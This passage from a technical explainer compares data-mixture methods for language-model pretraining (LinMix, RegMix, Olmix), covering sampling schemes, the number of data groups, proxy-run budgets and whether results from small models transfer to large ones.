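If half of the runs use 49% tutorials and the other half use 51%, the variance of the estimated effect of tutorials is 2,500 times as large as it would be if half used no tutorials and half used only tutorials. Noise can easily hide the effect of changing two percentage points of the text.

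Most regression studies, including RegMix, draw their mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. Researchers usually center it on a flattened version of the corpus's natural shares. Mixtures stay close to that center when the distribution's concentration setting is high, but a few groups dominate each mixture when it is low.

Caps on the groups' shares make a low concentration hard to use. Developers set these caps so that the final model doesn't train on the same scarce text too many times. With hundreds of groups, a mixture dominated by a few of them nearly always exceeds a cap, and the sampler has to reject it. To get enough valid mixtures, researchers must raise the concentration, which moves the mixtures back toward the center.

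### LinMix with 24 and 288 groups

Baniecki and colleagues designed LinMix, published in October 2026, to avoid this problem. For each proxy run, it puts the groups in random order and fills each one up to its cap until the token budget runs out. All groups except at most one are therefore either at their caps or absent. The next run uses the reverse order, so the groups that the first run left out go in first. These mixtures are as far from the center as the caps allow.

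They tested the method on the 200-billion-token corpus that Wettig and colleagues had labelled. They partitioned it once by the 24 topics and once by the 288 largest of the 576 possible topic-and-format bins, which cover 94% of the corpus. The caps limited each group to a little under six times its natural share. If all groups were equal in size, a mixture would contain about four of the 24 topics or about 51 of the 288 bins.

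The researchers trained 512 proxy models with 30 million parameters each for the topics, and 1,024 models with 60 million each for the bins. They did this once with the new sampling and once with Dirichlet sampling, then fitted three kinds of regression: the linear equation, an exponential one and the decision trees from RegMix.

With 24 groups, every regression predicted the ranking of held-out mixtures well under both kinds of sampling. With 288 groups, none exceeded a rank correlation of 0.39 on Dirichlet mixtures, even after Baniecki and colleagues tuned the concentration. With the new sampling, the linear equation did about as well as the best alternative, and half the runs gave a better fit than all 1,024 Dirichlet runs.

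They also trained one-billion-parameter models on the mixtures each method chose. The table shows these models' accuracy in percent. ARC is the average of two school science tests, and HellaSwag tests everyday common sense. The RegMix and Olmix rows use Dirichlet sampling.

| Mixing method | ARC, 24 groups | ARC, 288 groups | HellaSwag, 24 groups | HellaSwag, 288 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture | 43.7 | 43.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
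| RegMix | 49.6 | 44.9 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Olmix | 48.6 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| LinMix | 51.0 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 61.5 |

With 288 groups, LinMix beat the better of the two other methods by 6.2 points on ARC and 6.5 on HellaSwag. When the target was HellaSwag together with PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the lead was 4.9 points. The relative gain averaged 11% across the three targets.

The effect of splitting depended on both the method and the test. Splitting lowered RegMix's ARC score by 4.7 points, erasing about four fifths of its earlier gain over the natural mixture, as the trade-off predicts when the runs provide little information about each group. For LinMix, splitting raised the HellaSwag score by 4.7 points but left the ARC score almost unchanged. One plausible reason is that format matters more for HellaSwag, whose questions often come from how-to articles, while topic labels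 already identify most of the text that helps with ARC's science questions.

However, besides having more groups, the finer partition added format labels and used larger proxy models, and twice as many of them. Splitting every topic at random into 12 parts would isolate the disadvantage of having more groups, because random parts add effects to estimate without adding any information.

### How much of the gain came from the sampling?

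The 0.39 correlation understates how well Dirichlet sampling worked. Baniecki and colleagues tested each regression on held-out mixtures sampled the same way as the ones it was fitted to. The Dirichlet mixtures were so alike that their HellaSwag losses varied only a fifth as much as those of the other set, and smaller differences are harder to rank, even for a regression with fairly good coefficients.

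Baniecki and colleagues also fitted the linear equation to the Dirichlet runs with 288 groups and chose the mixture in the same way as LinMix. The resulting model scored 59.7 on HellaSwag, compared with 61.5 for LinMix with the new sampling and 55.0 for Olmix. Most of LinMix's lead over Olmix on this test therefore came from the linear equation and the rule for choosing the mixture. Each score comes from a single training run, so the remaining 1.8 points are uncertain.

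A mixture with about 50 groups can do well even if the coefficients for several of them are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. In an attribution study that singles out one group, no other errors offset the error in that group's coefficient.

The caps may also have put Dirichlet sampling at a disadvantage. Baniecki and colleagues applied them to all proxy mixtures, which forced the Dirichlet mixtures toward the center. In experiments with 24 topics, Chen and colleagues, who developed Olmix, got better results when they ignored the caps in the proxy runs and applied them only to the final mixture. The prediction error of their one-billion-parameter models on correct answers was 0.765 bits per byte, compared with 0.786 when they applied the caps at both stages.

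The number of groups also affects which rule works better for turning coefficients into a mixture. LinMix's basic rule fills the groups with the highest coefficients up to their caps. With 24 topics and HellaSwag as the target, it filled four: Health, Home & Hobbies, Food & Dining and Adult. The resulting model scored 54.3, no better than a model trained on the natural mixture. A variant that assumes diminishing returns from each group added four more topics and reached the 56.8 in the table. With 288 groups, the basic rule already spread the budget over many bins, and the variant did slightly worse, at 61.0.

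### Does a valuable group stay valuable when it is split?

Under LinMix's linear model, a group's coefficient is the average of its parts' coefficients, weighted by size:

$$\beta_S = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n_S}\,\beta_j.$$

Here $n_j$ is the amount of text in part $j$, and $n_S$ is the amount in the whole group. At least one part must therefore be as valuable as the whole group, but the others may be much less valuable.

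Suppose a Science group consists of 20% tutorials, with a coefficient of 6, and 80% news reports, with a coefficient of 1, where higher is better. Science as a whole has a coefficient of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If all other text has a coefficient of 1.5, a developer with a single Science group would add more Science, most of it news. If tutorials and news were separate groups, the developer would add tutorials and cut science news, which is less useful than other text.

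Splitting one group can change the apparent value of another group that was not split. Baniecki and colleagues subtract the average coefficient from every group's coefficient, so a positive score means "better than the average group". If three groups have coefficients of 5, 3 and 0, the average is about 2.7 and the second group scores about +0.3. Splitting the first group into three parts that each have a coefficient of 5 raises the average to 3.6 and lowers the second group's score to −0.6. In the variant of LinMix that assumes diminishing returns, the second group would then receive no weight, provided that the groups with positive scores hold enough text to fill the budget. Readers therefore need the full list of groups to interpret a claim that one group is better or worse than average.

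### When keeping a group whole costs nothing

Chen and colleagues studied what happens to a mixture when developers split one of its groups. A single weight on the whole group keeps its parts in their natural proportions. If the best mixture also uses those proportions, splitting the group doesn't improve the result, and the best balance among the other groups stays the same. If the best mixture uses different proportions, developers can't reach it without splitting the group.

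If the Science group described above makes up 30% of the training text, 6% of the text is tutorials and 24% is news. That works if the best mixture has one part tutorials to four parts news. But if the best mixture is 20% tutorials and 10% news, no weight on Science will produce it. Reaching 20% tutorials would require training only on Science, which would make the other 80% news. The best compromise might give Science only a modest weight, and a researcher could conclude that science text matters little even though its tutorials matter a great deal.

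After splitting a group, developers can get by with fewer training runs if they keep the ratios among the other groups fixed. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, three groups have weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a developer splits the first in two. The second and third groups keep their one-to-two ratio and count as a single group in the new regression, which then estimates three effects instead of four.

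Chen and colleagues compared two ways of updating group weights over five changes to a corpus, which grew from 24 groups to 64. One change split a collection of scientific PDFs into 21 topics. Recomputing every weight after each change took 832 proxy runs and lowered the average prediction error on 52 tasks by 12.2% relative to the natural mixture. Recomputing only the weights of the groups affected by each change took 216 runs and lowered the error by 11.6%.

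The shortcut works less well when the new groups help with the same tasks as the old ones. Adding 15 groups of source code greatly changed the best weight for the web topic Software Development but barely changed the balance among the other topics. A group's best weight therefore depends on which other groups are available, so web pages about programming may get a different weight in a study that includes code as separate groups than in one that doesn't.

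### How many runs does each group need?

The regression used by Chen and colleagues needs at least $d+1$ proxy runs for a unique solution with $d$ groups. To find out how the number of runs should grow with the number of groups, they chose mixtures for 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics with one to five times this minimum. The error depended on the multiple and hardly at all on the number of topics, and it was close to zero at three or more times the minimum. One-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern for 6 and 24 topics.

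By this rule, 24 groups need 75 runs, 288 groups need 867, and the 9,841 websites that Thrush and colleagues scored would need about 29,500. The rule fits the earlier formula, in which a coefficient's variance stays the same if runs and groups grow together.

But that formula assumes single-group runs, which caps rule out. According to the theory behind LinMix, the extra variance due to the caps is roughly proportional to the number of groups. The number of runs would then have to grow with the square of the number of groups to keep each coefficient equally precise. Chen and colleagues tested this rule on at most 24 topics, and they measured the quality of the chosen mixture, which is less demanding than estimating every group's coefficient precisely. The rule may therefore underestimate the runs needed for attribution with hundreds of capped groups.

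Baniecki and colleagues estimate that training 512 proxy models with 30 million parameters each would take about 100 GPU hours, only 4% of the time needed to train a four-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens. But for researchers who only want to attribute the abilities of an existing model, the proxy runs may be the main use of compute.

With few runs per group, the choice of regression also affects the result. In tests by Chen and colleagues with 24 topics, an equation based on power laws fitted best with 25 runs, and an exponential one fitted best with 75 or more. RegMix's decision trees still fitted poorly with 118 runs. Two studies with the same groups and mixtures could therefore rank the groups differently because they used different equations.

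The best type of mixture also varied with the partition. Proxy runs that left out some groups gave better results for topics, while runs that included every group worked better for sources. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because developers choose sources deliberately, so each contributes something, whereas a web corpus contains topics that a model can do without. Only runs that leave out a group show directly how a model performs without it.

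### Why there is no best number

Gradient clusters give the clearest example of an intermediate number working best. Xu and colleagues, who developed DoGraph, varied the number of clusters and measured the trained model's perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. Perplexity fell as the number of clusters rose from 7 to 11, then increased with more clusters. They suggest that too few clusters mix different gradient patterns, while too many split coherent ones.

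The best number of clusters, 11, may depend partly on the batch size. Xu and colleagues describe clustering the documents in each training batch, and the batches for their GPT-2 models held 48 documents. Eleven clusters would then contain four or five documents each on average. With many more clusters, some of the average gradients would be computed from only one or two documents. A larger batch might have favored more clusters.

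Other studies settled on very different numbers of groups. Ge and colleagues regrouped instruction datasets into 7 to 100 clusters. LinMix did much better with 288 groups than with 24 on one test, but no better on another. These studies differ in their data, how they formed groups and what they measured. Even on the same corpus, RegMix did better with 24 groups and LinMix with 288, so the best number depends on the method and the target.

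The number of groups that gives the best mixture may be wrong for attribution. If two groups have the same effect, a developer who only wants a better model loses nothing by merging them, but an auditor may still want to know how much each contributed. Conversely, a developer may choose a mixture using 288 noisy coefficients that are too uncertain to support a claim about any single group.

The trade-off is milder for influence methods because adding groups doesn't require new training runs. The main drawback is that a fixed sample leaves fewer documents in each group. With 12 times as many groups, the standard error of each group's mean becomes about 3.5 times as large, assuming a similar spread of scores within each group. Researchers can offset this by scoring more documents.

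### Do small models rank data as large ones do?

More groups require more proxy runs, which are practical only if the models are small. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of small and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures of web topics and compared how the mixtures ranked at each size. The rank correlation was 0.73 for models with one million parameters and about 0.9 for those with 15 million or more. Chen and colleagues also examined the public code for RegMix and found that its "one-million-parameter" models had closer to 15 million parameters, which would explain why Liu and colleagues got good results with them.

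Using 288 groups, Baniecki and colleagues tested whether the linear equation transfers to larger models. They fitted it to 1,024 models with 30 million parameters and used it to rank models with 60 and 100 million parameters trained on the same mixtures. The rank correlation was at least 0.95 with LinMix's sampling and at most 0.42 with Dirichlet sampling. This test did not cover new mixtures, and the larger models were only two to three times the size of the small ones.

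Xu and colleagues are more skeptical, citing a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues as evidence that small models' sensitivity to different kinds of data doesn't reliably carry over to large ones. Training settings may explain some of the disagreement. Baniecki and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which lower learning rates brought dataset rankings from small models closer to those from large models.

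Even with a correlation of 0.9, the ranking can be wrong at the top, where developers choose their mixture. In the Olmix experiments, the mixture with the best predicted score for 30-million-parameter models did worse at one billion parameters than a mixture closer to the natural proportions. A correlation across whole mixtures is also weak evidence about small groups, because a few large or influential groups can determine most of the ranking.

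The largest experiment used models with four billion parameters. Baniecki and colleagues added mathematical text and 15 programming languages to the 24 web topics, for a total of 40 groups, and chose mixtures using 512 proxy models of about 100 million parameters each. The table shows the percentage of problems the four-billion-parameter models solved on each test when the mixture targeted that test.

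| Mixing method | MBPP (programming) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture | 30.4 | 21.4 |
| RegMix | 30.4 | 13.5 |
| Olmix | 30.2 | 29.4 |
| LinMix | 44.4 | 33.7 |

LinMix's results show that effects measured in small models can be used to improve a model almost 40 times their size. RegMix used proxy models of the same size, but the large model trained on its mixture was worse at mathematics than the one trained on the natural mixture. Whether results from small models carry over therefore depends on the sampling and the regression as well as on the size of the proxy models.
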